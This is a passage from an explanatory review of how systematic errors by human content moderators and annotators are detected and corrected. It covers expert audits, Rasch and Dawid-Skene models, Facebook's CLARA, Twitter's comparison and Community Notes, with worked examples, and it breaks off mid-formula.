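The effect of repetition has been measured better, and in professional moderators. People tend to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024), 199 employees of a moderation contractor, most of them in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, and the effect was about the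 same for true and false headlines.

Three points is a small shift, but it came from a single earlier exposure, and a viral falsehood reaches everyone who reviews misinformation. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, the effect on false headlines disappeared among those who first judged whether the headlines were accurate rather than how interesting they were. Reviewing posts for false claims may therefore give moderators some protection, while checking the same posts for spam or nudity may not. However, Lin and colleagues measured belief, not decisions to remove posts.

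The evidence that time pressure affects moderators comes mostly from other kinds of work. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review, describes an experiment in which people testing software under time pressure were more efficient but less effective. The same could easily be true of moderators, but that experiment can't show whether time pressure would make them harsher, more lenient or just more erratic.

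### Hundreds of rules, limited time

Video reviewers' working conditions lead them to miss violations far more often than to report false ones. *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews*, by Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, describes reviewers at Google who have to apply hundreds of detailed policies in a limited time per video. They can't remember every policy for every scene, and they often choose which parts of a long video to watch. Voting can make the problem worse, because if three people watch different parts of a video and only one sees a brief violation, the other two outvote the person who was right.

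The researchers tested a tool in which a model suggests where in a video a violation might be and which policy it breaks. One version covered 7 policies and the next covered 18. For violence, the number of covered policies rose from 2 to 9, and reviewers' recall was 35% higher than with the earlier version. Reviewers had evidently been missing violations that they could recognise when the tool pointed them out. But the tool reduces searching as well as reminding reviewers of the policies, and its display also changed between versions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a long list of policies.

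Google's expert reviewers have no fixed productivity targets, but their better work doesn't prove that more time helps, because they are also more experienced and had made better decisions over a long period. The tool also creates a new shared influence, because reviewers who rely on its suggestions may all miss whatever the model misses.

### Rater state: a proposal without raters

Distress could affect labels even when the question, the form and the time limit stay the same. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one person who labelled misogynistic tweets said their answers could depend on their mood that day, and another needed to leave the computer about every half hour when labelling hate speech. These accounts are believable, but they don't measure how labels change.

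Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for such changes. Their subject is the data that companies collect by asking people which of two chatbot answers is better, but the algebra works equally well for moderation. If a share f of the ratings comes from people under strain, and strain changes the probability of a yes by δ, then:

average rating = rating without strain + f × δ

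If the question or the working conditions shift 20% of ratings by 15 points in the same direction, the average moves by 3 points. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't reduce this shift. Correlation between raters doesn't change its size either, but makes it harder to measure.

These numbers are all illustrative, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measured no real raters. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where such strain is well documented, but that evidence concerns workers' wellbeing, not the accuracy of their labels. Their planned pilot study would test whether their measures of emotional style work on answers from three versions of an open language model. Even a positive result couldn't show that tired or distressed raters had caused the style.

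A direct test needs records of who gave each rating, when, and what that person had viewed beforehand, but companies keep these records private. If strain affects ratings, they should drift as a rater's exposure to disturbing material builds up, and the ratings of people who share a workload should drift together. The hypothesis would lose support if ratings stayed stable after controlling for changes in topic and guidelines. The researchers also suggest comparing ratings under neutral and deliberately stressful conditions to separate the effects of strain from those of changes in the work itself, but they warn that the experiment could retraumatise participants.

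## How can systematic rater error be detected?

Raters can err in the same direction because of who they are, what questions are on the form or how they work. Platforms usually check their labels by measuring how closely the raters agree and by testing the classifier on labelled items held out of its training. Neither check would reveal an error that all the raters share, because the raters agree on it and the test labels contain it too. *Rater effects*, an editorial on performance testing, notes that the standard approach to rater error in research on exam grading also relies heavily on agreement and reliability statistics.

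### Two platforms with identical ratings

Suppose two platforms ask their raters to grade complaints about Ruritanian landlords from 0 to 100. The first platform's lenient policy calls for a grade of 40, but its raters grade these comments 15 points too high. The second platform's stricter policy calls for a 55, and its raters apply it accurately. The average grade is 55 on both platforms. If the individual raters' quirks and mistakes also match, the two sets of ratings are identical, and you can't tell from the ratings alone which platform's raters are biased.

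Anything the platforms calculate from those spreadsheets will be the same for both, including the agreement coefficient, the classifier and its accuracy on held-out comments. So no calculation on the ratings alone can show which platform has biased raters. Hiring more raters or using a more sophisticated statistical model won't help, because the two spreadsheets would still match. Detecting the bias requires outside information, such as the policy team's ruling on what grade these comments should get. The platforms could instead assume something, such as that the pool is right on average, but that assumption would then determine the answer.

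The ratings can still show that raters differ. If two raters give the same comment a 30 and a 70, and the policy calls for a single grade, at least one of them is wrong. Several of the tools below detect such differences, so they can find errors that only some raters make.

### Test items and expert audits

The cheapest outside information comes from hidden test items, which are posts with known answers that the platform mixes into the raters' ordinary work. They show how often each rater is wrong and, with enough items, how often the rater makes each type of mistake (the rater confusion matrix). They can also expose an error that every rater makes, but only if the test includes the kind of post that causes it. A shared bias is least likely to appear in clear cases, which a platform may be tempted to choose because nobody can dispute the answers.

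The errors a test can detect also depend on its known answers. The tweets known to be hateful in the Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues could catch an annotator who missed hate speech, but not one who called every tweet hateful. And if the "known" answer is the majority vote of earlier raters, anyone who doesn't share the majority's mistake will be marked wrong.

Small tests are also imprecise. A rater who gets 2 of 20 test items wrong has a measured error rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 32%. Combining the results of 200 raters gives a much better estimate of the pool's average error rate, but if they all answered the same 20 items, the estimate still covers only those items.

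In an expert audit, policy experts re-label a random sample of the posts that raters have already labelled. This avoids the problem of choosing test items, because the sample includes kinds of posts that nobody thought to test. Violations are rare, however, which makes the audit harder. Suppose raters flagged 200 of 10,000 comments. Experts re-label all 200 and agree with 150 of the flags. They also re-label 500 of the 9,800 comments that the raters passed, and find 5 violations.

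An error rate of only 1% among the 9,800 passed comments means 98 missed violations, so the raters caught 150 out of 248 and missed 40%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five comments, and the true share missed could easily be as low as 18% or as high as 60%. An audit of the whole stream would also include very few complaints about Ruritanian landlords. To find a bias on one kind of comment, the platform has to sample that kind separately.

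Many projects save money by showing experts only the items that raters disagree about. In *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues, 2020), two trained annotators sorted each of 20,000 tweets from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic into one of five categories, including hostility towards East Asia, criticism of an East Asian government or other target, and neutral. They disagreed on 4,478 tweets (22%), and an expert made the final decision on each of those.

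On the disputed tweets, the experts chose "neutral" less often than the annotators did (29% of labels versus 34%) and labelled tweets hostile more often (35% versus about 32%). In 347 cases, the expert chose a category that neither annotator had picked, so by the expert's standard both annotators were wrong. Both were presumably also wrong on some of the 15,522 tweets where they agreed, but the experts didn't review those. If both annotators mistook criticism for hostility, the error stayed in the final dataset.

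### Repeats, matched pairs and second pools

A platform can also measure momentary noise by asking raters to judge the same item again, after enough time to forget it. If raters repeat their own answer 90% of the time but match a colleague's only 75% of the time, noise can't explain all the disagreement, and the raters must differ in some stable way. Repeat ratings don't show who is right, though, because raters with a fixed bias could give the same wrong answers both times.

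Matched pairs are more revealing. The platform writes two versions of a comment that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Another Ruritanian landlord. All crooks, send them back." and the same comment about Freedonians (both nationalities are fictional). If the policy protects all nationalities alike, both versions should get the same label, whatever it is. If 60% of raters flag one version and 50% flag the other, the pool is treating the two groups differently. Matched pairs can detect this bias even if every rater shares it.

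This comparison doesn't contradict the argument about identical spreadsheets, because the policy's principle of equal treatment supplies the outside information. It can't show which version the raters got wrong, and it would miss a pool that is equally harsh on all nationalities. Each rater should see only one version, because anyone who saw both would guess the purpose. Detecting a 10-point gap reliably takes almost 400 independent ratings of each version, so the comparison should be done occasionally, on a few templates.

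Matched posts are harder to write for dialect than for nationality, because rewriting a post in another dialect can change its tone. In their study of raters' attitudes, Sap and colleagues used different posts for each category, so they could compare how people with different beliefs rated the same posts, but not how people would rate the same message in two dialects.

Platforms can also recruit a second pool and compare its labels with the first pool's. Unofficial Google Data Science describes a statistic for this called *cross-replication reliability*. It resembles kappa, except that each pair of raters has one member from each pool:

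cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between the pools / disagreement expected by chance)

Noise within either pool lowers this number even if the pools have the same view of every item. To allow for that, the method divides by the agreement within each pool:

normalised value = cross-kappa / √(agreement within pool 1 × agreement within pool 2)

Suppose agreement is 0.5 within one pool and 0.6 within the other, and the cross-kappa is 0.4. The normalised value is 0.4 / 0.55, or 0.73. It can usually be read as the correlation between the two pools' average ratings with noise removed, so a value well below 1 suggests that the pools judge some items differently. In Google's test of labelling tools for ads, the new tools brought individual generalists only slightly closer to the experts, but the normalised value improved much more. Google could therefore tell that the combined labels had become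 more accurate.

The second pool in that test was made up of experts, so the comparison measured validity. When both pools are ordinary raters, a high value shows only that the two pools agree.

### When the classifier disagrees with the label

A trained classifier can help find mistakes in its own data. It scores each item from the labels of similar items, so when its prediction conflicts with the recorded label, the label may be wrong. Vidgen and colleagues examined 340 tweets that their best classifier had apparently misclassified, out of 2,000 kept out of training. They decided that the classifier was right and the annotators were wrong in 58 cases (17%).

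The researchers looked only at tweets where the classifier and the label conflicted, so they warn against concluding that 17% of the dataset is mislabelled. They think the true rate is probably far lower. The analysis left out tweets where the classifier agreed with a wrong label, so the 58 tweets, about 3% of the 2,000, don't provide an estimate of the error rate either.

Comparing a classifier's predictions with its training labels can miss a bias that most raters share. If most raters wrongly flag complaints about Ruritanian landlords, the classifier learns to flag them too, so its predictions match the wrong labels. It disagrees with the few raters' labels that correctly mark such complaints as harmless. A reviewer who trusted the classifier would then change those correct labels and make the bias worse.

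The method can find a systematic error that is too rare or too inconsistent for the classifier to learn. Of the 58 mistakes, 22 were detailed labels on tweets that weren't really about East Asia, often because annotators relied too much on the hashtags. This reliance is a common cause that the researchers could address with better annotator training. The other 36 were plain misuses of the main categories.

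### Separating harsh raters from bad comments

A rater who flags 60% of comments may be harsh, or may have received worse comments than everyone else. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing, tries to separate the two. It describes how likely a rater is to choose one answer on a scale instead of the answer just below it:

log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ + α − τ

Here P(k) is the probability of answer k, such as "strongly agree", and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next milder answer, "agree". θ is how hateful the comment is. δ is the difficulty of the question, which is higher for "Does this call for genocide?" than for "Is this disrespectful?". α is the rater's severity, and τ is how hard it is to move up from answer k − 1 to answer k. (Hate speech studies that use "severity" in the opposite sense subtract the rater term instead.)

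Suppose two raters answer one yes-or-no question about each comment. Each rater judges a separate batch of 100 comments, and both judge a third batch. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all the comments within a batch are equally hateful.

| Batch | Flagged by rater A | Flagged by rater B |
|---|---|---|
| A's own batch | 73% | – |
| Shared batch | 50% | 27% |
| B's own batch | – | 50% |

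On the shared batch, A's log-odds of flagging a comment are log(50/50) = 0 and B's are log(27/73), or about −1, so A is more severe by 1. On the other two batches, A's log-odds are 1 and B's are 0. Adding 1 to B's figure to adjust for this difference gives 1 for both. The two batches are therefore equally hateful, although A's looks much worse in the raw figures, and A would have flagged 73% of B's comments as well.

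The calculation gives the difference between the two raters' severity but not how severe either one is. If both raters' severity goes up by 1 and every comment's hatefulness goes down by 1, the model predicts the same ratings. Researchers usually set the average severity to zero. This doesn't affect comparisons between raters, but using the resulting comment scores as the policy's correct answers assumes that the pool of raters is right on average.

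Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, used this model to build the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the collection of comments mentioned earlier. Crowd workers answered ten questions about each comment. The questions' estimated difficulty rose from −2.6 for negative sentiment to 3.1 for genocide, much as the researchers had expected. The estimates of rater severity had a reliability of 0.94, so nearly all of the variation in them reflected real differences between raters.

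The model used by Kennedy and colleagues only removes differences between raters, so a bias they all share can remain in the adjusted scores, which the researchers call "debiased". The researchers note that several raters can agree on a biased assessment. They also argue that removing rater bias makes agreement coefficients unnecessary as a check on quality. They have a point, because a harsh rater and a lenient one should give different answers if each is consistent.

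The researchers had one check independent of the ratings. Before the main study, they had sorted a set of reference comments into levels, from supportive speech to calls for genocide. The average scores rose from level to level, although some neighbouring levels were hard to tell apart. This is decent evidence that the raters put comments in the right order overall. It can't show whether the raters as a group were too harsh or too lenient, because a uniform shift in scores would leave the order unchanged.

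### What the model assumes about shared items

The example could not have been solved without the shared batch. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) explain in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that even several ratings per item aren't enough if one group of raters judges items that no other rater sees. Suppose a night shift labels all the posts from one country and a day shift labels the rest. If the night shift flags more, nobody can tell whether its raters are harsher or its posts are worse.

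Raters don't all have to judge the same items, as long as a chain of shared items connects them. In the hate speech study, each rater received 6 reference comments and 20 ordinary ones. Each ordinary comment also went to three other raters. Kennedy and colleagues confirmed that this linked everyone into a single network, with no more than six steps between any two raters or comments. One version of DICES, the set of safety ratings mentioned earlier, has the simplest design, with 104 people all rating the same 350 chatbot conversations. Researchers have also fitted the Rasch model to data from DICES.

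Random assignment can partly replace having several raters label the same posts. If each rater gets a large random batch, the batches should contain about the same proportion of violating posts, and differences in how often raters flag posts will mostly reflect how strict the raters are. Platforms that route posts by language or topic don't have this option.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to scores that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Adjusting for these differences changed the ranking of the systems. However, the researchers had to fit a separate model for each system because they couldn't estimate one for all of them together. The adjusted scores are therefore comparable across systems only if the raters were, on average, equally severe towards each one,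 and this can't be confirmed from the ratings.

The basic model also assumes that a rater is equally severe about all types of content. A rater who is harsh on swearing but lenient on racism, like the conservative participants in the attitudes study, could get an average severity score and look fair. To detect this, researchers add a term for each combination of rater and type of content, an approach they call *differential rater functioning*.

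The Measuring Hate Speech corpus suits this kind of analysis because it records both the raters' demographics and the groups that each comment targets (Sachdeva, 2022, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*). Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used it in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* and found that raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* used a simpler method, fitting a separate Rasch model to the posts about each of eight social groups. This gave every participant a score for each group, showing how readily that person saw hate speech against it compared with the other participants.

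Like the severity estimates, these terms describe raters only relative to one another. If the entire pool is too harsh on landlord complaints, the model will overestimate how hateful those complaints are. Sachdeva and Boudol ran into the same limit when they placed nine language models on the scale that human raters had set. All nine were more inclined than the median human to see comments as hateful, and even more so when a comment targeted Muslims. It would take reference labels to tell whether the language models are too harsh on such comments or the humans are too lenient.

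### Raters who use the scale differently

Raters can also differ in how much of a graded scale they use. One person gives grades from 1 to 7, while another mostly uses the middle grades. The second rater is too harsh on the mildest comments and too lenient on the worst, so the errors can cancel out and their average severity can look normal. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish detected this by estimating the steps between grades (the τ in the formula) separately for each rater. Steps that are far apart suggest that a rater avoids the ends of the scale, and one of the 15 raters stood out in this way.

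One proposed method is to flag the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure for review. This is a sensible way to decide whom to retrain first, but it flags 5% of raters however good or bad the pool is, so it can't be used to estimate how common systematic error is.

Whole groups may also use a scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*. People of different ages, genders and ethnicities rated the harm in AI-generated images from 0 to 4, and experts following detailed guidelines labelled the same images safe or unsafe. If, for example, experts label 20% of the images that one group scores 2 as unsafe, but 60% of those that another group scores 2, then averaging the two groups' scores mixes numbers that mean different things.

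For each group, the researchers measure whether the share of images that experts call unsafe rises with every step up the group's scale. If the share is 50% for images scored 2 and for those scored 3, the group's choice between the two scores doesn't reflect any difference in harm. The researchers also measure whether the group gives unsafe images higher scores than safe ones. The final measure is the harmonic mean of the two, so a group has to do well on both. Raters who use only the two ends of the scale can do well on more familiar statistics such as AUC.

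The first measure mixes how a group uses the scale with how it judges severity. A group gets the top score only if experts call all of the images in the upper part of its scale unsafe and none of those in the lower part. A group that puts the images in the right order still scores lower if it gives high ratings to images that the experts don't call unsafe.

When no expert labels are available, Mishra and colleagues suggest using the ratings of everyone outside the group as the standard. This is cheaper, but it measures how well a group's scores follow the other raters' scores. A minority that recognises a coded insult everyone else misses would therefore look less responsive to harm.

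### Noise audits

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend that organisations run *noise audits*, in which several decision-makers judge the same cases to measure how much their decisions vary. A noise audit needs no correct answers, so it can cover far more content than experts could label. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues audited nine offensive-speech filters using three million YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC.

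Fleiss's kappa for the nine filters was between 0.22 and 0.27, depending on the channel. Nearly half of the comments got no flags, and all nine filters flagged only 0.03%. About 17.5% of comments got a flag from exactly one filter, so whether a platform would act on them depended on which filter it used. Another 10.1% got flags from four or five filters.

Eight of the nine filters were copies of the same language model, each trained on a different public dataset, so most of the variation must come from the training data. Rater bias could explain some of it, but the datasets also came from different websites and defined offensive content differently, and the researchers reduced these definitions to a single yes-or-no label. A filter trained on a broad definition will flag more comments than one trained on a narrow definition, even if both sets of raters followed their instructions.

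The audit shows that at least some of the filters would be wrong under any single policy, but it doesn't show which ones. A platform could learn more from the method by training the same model separately on labels from each of its own rating teams, all of which follow one policy, and comparing the models' predictions on a large set of unlabelled comments. Experts could then audit the comments on which the models differ most.

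### Who checks the experts?

Test items and expert audits depend on accurate reference labels. Unofficial Google Data Science points out that these "golden" labels have the same weaknesses as other human ratings, because some items are ambiguous, concepts change over time, and experts make mistakes. It recommends measuring how well the experts agree with one another, because their level of agreement limits how closely other raters can match them.

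Expert errors can make raters look worse or better in an audit than they are. If raters and experts each mislabel 5% of comments independently, they will disagree on 9.5%, almost twice the raters' true error rate. Shared errors make raters look better. If raters wrongly flag 60% of harmless complaints about landlords, and experts also flag two thirds of the comments the raters wrongly flagged, the audit will put the raters' error rate on these complaints at 20%.

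Experts are more likely to share the raters' errors when they trained the raters or can see their answers. The two experts in the East Asian prejudice study had written the guidelines, so they were well placed to interpret them. But they saw both annotators' labels before deciding, and only one expert ruled on each disputed tweet, so the two experts' rulings can't be checked against each other.

A stricter audit would have at least two experts label each item independently, without seeing the raters' answers, and name the part of the policy they relied on. Any disagreement would go to the policy team, whose ruling defines the correct label. The team therefore can't be wrong in the way a rater can, but it can contradict itself. Sending it some old cases again after a few months, with the nationality changed, would test for such contradictions.

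## How can biased ratings be corrected before or during training?

A platform that suspects its raters make systematic errors can correct the labels before training a classifier, or keep the labels and adjust the training to account for the errors. Both approaches require knowing which mistakes the raters make and how often. Expert audits can provide this information, but they are expensive, so platforms and researchers often try to estimate it from existing ratings.

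### Estimating raters' errors without reference labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. They wanted to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true answer. Their method estimates how often each rater makes each type of mistake (the confusion matrix). For a yes-or-no question, this requires only two numbers per rater, *sensitivity* (the share of violations the rater flags) and *specificity* (the share of harmless items the rater clears).

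If we knew the true labels, we could simply count each rater's errors. If we knew the raters' error rates, we could work out the probable true labels. We know neither, so the method goes back and forth between them:

1. Guess the true labels, usually from the raters' votes.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate each rater's sensitivity and specificity and the overall share of violations.
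3. Use those numbers to recalculate the probability that each item is a violation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an example of the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". Ready-made versions exist, including one from the labelling company Toloka.

As an example of step 3, suppose 10% of comments are violations and three reviewers rate one comment. A strong reviewer, who catches 90% of violations and clears 95% of harmless comments, rates it harmless. Two weak reviewers, who are each right 60% of the time on both violations and harmless comments, rate it a violation.

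| | Probability if violating | Probability if harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Strong reviewer says no | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| One weak reviewer says yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The other weak reviewer says yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.0036 | 0.1368 |

Given these votes, the probability that the comment is a violation (the *posterior* probability) is 0.0036 / (0.0036 + 0.1368), or about 2.6%. A majority vote would have labeled it a violation. Eleven weak reviewers would have to say yes to bring the probability above 50%.

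It may seem odd that the method can tell strong reviewers from weak ones without any correct answers. It does so by comparing how often different pairs of raters agree. Take three raters who are each equally accurate on violating and harmless comments. A and B agree on 74% of comments, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If their errors are independent, then for any two raters:

(2 × first rater's accuracy − 1) × (2 × second rater's accuracy − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1

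The right-hand side is 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of A's term: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

But 0.64 has another square root, −0.8. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement if every true label were reversed, so it is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which solution is right. Dawid and Skene's method normally avoids the reversed solution because it starts from the raters' votes, in effect assuming that the raters are mostly right.

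### What a shared bias does to the estimates

The method also assumes that each rater's error rates are the same for every kind of item, and that raters' errors are independent given the true label. All of these assumptions fail if most raters in the pool misread complaints about Ruritanian landlords.

Three raters flagged the original landlord comment and two cleared it, although the policy allows it. Suppose the method has estimated, from thousands of ordinary comments, that all five raters have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that 10% of comments are violations. Each yes vote then multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and each no vote multiplies them by 0.10 / 0.95. The posterior probability of a violation is 88%, so the method gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the soft label of 0.6 did. With four yes votes and one no, the probability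 would be 99.9%.

The error then distorts the method's estimates of each rater's accuracy. Suppose 10% of comments are real violations and another 2% are harmless landlord complaints that the method has counted as violations. A rater who catches 95% of the real violations and clears every landlord complaint gets an estimated sensitivity of 9.5 / 12, or 79%. A rater who catches just as many violations but flags all the complaints gets 96%. From then on, the method will give more weight to the second rater's ratings.

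The method is good at finding individual raters who are careless or unusually strict. But like the Rasch model, it needs outside information to reveal an error that most raters share.

### Facebook's system

Facebook's CLARA system applies this approach on a large scale. It estimates how common violations are, each reviewer's confusion matrix, and the true label of each item. It can also treat scores from machine-learning models as votes from additional "artificial reviewers".

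CLARA's main practical use is to decide when an item needs another review. Suppose the platform wants to be 95% sure of each decision. If the strong reviewer from the table sees a comment first and finds no violation, the probability of a violation is 1.2%, and the platform can stop. If a weak reviewer sees it first and finds one, the probability is 14%, so the platform asks someone else. Nguyen and colleagues report that in production this reduced the number of reviews by up to 20% compared with majority voting. More certainty requires more reviews, and each team can choose the balance between them.

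The 20% is a saving in labour and doesn't measure bias. The published curve of accuracy against cost comes from simulated true labels and simulated mistakes. A system that stops requesting reviews when it is confident will request the fewest extra reviews for items that mislead all reviewers in the same way. Treating a model as another reviewer carries a similar risk, because a model that learned from the same reviewers' decisions will repeat their errors, and CLARA will count those repeated errors as further evidence.

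The Facebook researchers recognised that reviewers' mistakes depend on how hard the item is, so they built a successor called Theodon, described in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022). Theodon lets each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity vary with a classifier's score for the item. A reviewer might be reliable on comments that score 0.1 and poor on those that score 0.6. A reviewer's error rates no longer have to be constant, but they can differ only between items with different scores. If landlord complaints and real attacks both score 0.6, Theodon uses the same error rates for both. It also starts by assuming that reviewers have a sensitivity and specificity of around 0.8, because the researchers expect most reviewers to be fairly accurate.

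They tested Theodon on public data with independent correct answers: sentences from film reviews and clips of music. Majority voting was generally the worst method. With three ratings per sentence, it scored 0.893 on *PR AUC*, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A version of Dawid and Skene's model scored 0.928 and Theodon scored 0.965. But the classifier whose scores Theodon uses got 0.921 without the crowd's ratings, so part of Theodon's advantage comes from starting with a decent classifier.

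### Twitter's comparison

Twitter tested whether such methods produce better moderation classifiers, with disappointing results. In *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, Shin and Schoenauer Sebag (2022) used about 380,000 tweets with 1.9 million ratings, typically five per tweet. The task was to identify "marginally abusive" tweets, which Twitter might stop recommending but not delete. They trained the same language model separately on majority labels and on labels from three methods that estimate raters' accuracy. They also tried two *multi-rater models*, which learn to predict each rater's answer and then average the predictions.

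| Method | PR AUC |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.685 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.686 |
| Multi-rater model, multi-label version | 0.682 |
| Multi-rater model, multi-task version | 0.676 |
| Snorkel | 0.675 |
| FlyingSquid | 0.660 |

Neither Dawid–Skene nor the multi-rater models differed significantly from majority voting. Snorkel and FlyingSquid, which estimate raters' accuracy in other ways, did significantly worse. (FlyingSquid relies on comparisons between groups of three raters, like the calculation above.) Shin and Schoenauer Sebag suggest that errors in estimating raters' accuracy may outweigh the benefit of using the estimates. Their dataset was also large enough that training on 80% of it worked about as well, and they think the methods might help more when data is scarce.

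However, the test labels were also majority votes. If Dawid–Skene had correctly overruled a majority, the classifier trained on its labels would have scored lower for learning the correction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these methods don't help predict what most raters will say, but weak evidence about whether they bring labels closer to the policy. The better results on film reviews and music, where the correct answers didn't come from a vote, suggest that the choice of test labels matters.

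Simpler changes helped a little. Raters who had labelled few tweets tended to have lower estimated accuracy, and every method did best with some of the 248 raters removed. Dropping the 48 least active raters removed almost none of the data and gave the best results for several methods. Soft labels improved PR AUC for all four ways of combining ratings, by less than 0.5% for majority voting and up to 2.5% for Snorkel.

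### Community Notes: agreement across a divide

X's fact-checking programme, Community Notes, also works from ratings alone, but it replaces the assumption that the majority is right. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. According to *Community Notes by X*, the system codes the ratings as 0 (not helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 1 (helpful) and explains each one as a sum of four terms. *Understanding Birdwatch*, named after the programme's original title, gives the formula, which in words is:

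rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The leniency term works like severity in the Rasch model, with the sign reversed. The model is unusual because of its last term, which raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions. The model infers viewpoints from who likes which notes, so raters don't have to declare a political party.

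Suppose 80% of the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20% have a viewpoint of −1, the overall average rating is 0.4, and all raters are equally lenient. One note gets a 1 from everyone in the larger group and a 0 from everyone in the smaller group. Another averages 0.8 in both groups. Both notes have a raw average of 0.8, but the formula gives the divisive note a quality of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.5, and the other note a quality of 0.4 and a viewpoint of 0. The model corrects for the imbalance between the groups without anyone having to measure it.

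*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) compared notes chosen this way with notes chosen by their overall average rating. In a survey experiment, the notes chosen by the model did better on the main measures. On Twitter, people who saw the model's chosen notes were significantly less likely to reshare the posts the notes were attached to.

In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that even when used for its intended purpose, the model gives careful and careless raters equal influence over a note's estimated quality once it has accounted for ideology. They propose a version that weights raters differently, partly to make manipulation harder.

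Applying the model to policy labels would be riskier. A helpful note should probably persuade people on both sides, but a post can break a rule even if one side sees nothing wrong with it. In the study of raters' attitudes by Sap and colleagues, conservative raters found anti-Black posts less racist than liberal raters did. The model would attribute much of that gap to viewpoint and give the posts a lower score for breaking the rule. And if both sides misread the landlord comment as an attack, the model would treat that label as broadly supported.

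### The same votes with an audit

Outside information can reverse the conclusion drawn from a set of votes. Suppose an expert audit finds that only 10% of landlord complaints are violations, and that raters flag 95% of those but also 60% of the harmless ones. A yes vote then multiplies the odds of a violation by only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, while a no vote is much stronger evidence because raters rarely clear a real violation. For the comment with three yes votes and two no votes, the probability of a violation falls from 88% to 0.7%. Even five yes votes out of five would give a probability of only 53%.

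The formula and the votes are the same as before. The only new ingredient is a set of error rates for this kind of comment, which the ratings could not have supplied. (The calculation still assumes that the raters err independently within this group of comments.)

### Reweighting the pool

A platform with the wrong mix of raters can give some of them more weight. In the earlier example of the Ruritanian greeting that outsiders take for a slur, a pool that is 10% Ruritanian produces a soft label of 0.73. If the policy team wants the two groups to count equally, each group's weight is its target share divided by its share of the pool:

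- Ruritanians: 0.5 / 0.1 = 5
- Outsiders: 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56

The expected label falls to 0.45, as it would in a pool that was half Ruritanian. But random error increases, because a few people now have a lot of influence. To estimate how many equally weighted raters would give the same random error, a standard approximation divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. For 100 raters, that gives 100² / 278, or about 36.

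Reweighting also can't use opinions that nobody collected. If each comment gets five raters from this pool, 59% of comments will have no Ruritanian rater. The platform would have to assign raters differently, or apply the weights across many similar comments during training and accept a less precise result.

The method corrects only errors that come from the mix of raters, and somebody has to decide what the right mix is. If both groups misread the guidelines in the same way, reweighting their ratings will not correct the error.

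Platforms can also weight individual raters by their accuracy on test items. For raters who are equally accurate on violating and harmless items, the posterior calculation gives a weight of log[accuracy / (1 − accuracy)]. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets more than five times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. At 50% the weight is zero, and below that it is negative, because the opposite of the rater's answer is more likely to be right. Weighting can correct labels even when most raters are wrong about a particular kind of comment, but only if the test items include that kind and the platform calculates separate weights for it.

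### Correcting the loss for known error rates

A platform can change the loss function instead of the labels. As before, let a be the probability that a violation gets the label "harmless" and b the probability that a harmless comment gets the label "violating". Bucarelli and colleagues describe two corrections from earlier work.

The *forward correction* converts the classifier's score q into the share of "violating" labels that the raters would produce if q were right:

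predicted share of labels = (1 − a) × q + b × (1 − q)

Training then compares this converted score with the recorded label. With the error rates used earlier for a severe pool (a = 0.05 and b = 0.2), the converted score is 0.2 + 0.75q. If half of a group of similar comments are labeled "violating", the best q is 0.4, which is the true share of violations. After training, the platform removes the conversion and uses q directly.

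The *backward correction* leaves the score alone and mixes the losses for the two possible labels. Write L1 for the ordinary loss if the true label is "violating" and L0 for the loss if it is "harmless". The corrected losses are:

recorded as violating: [(1 − b) × L1 − a × L0] / (1 − a − b)

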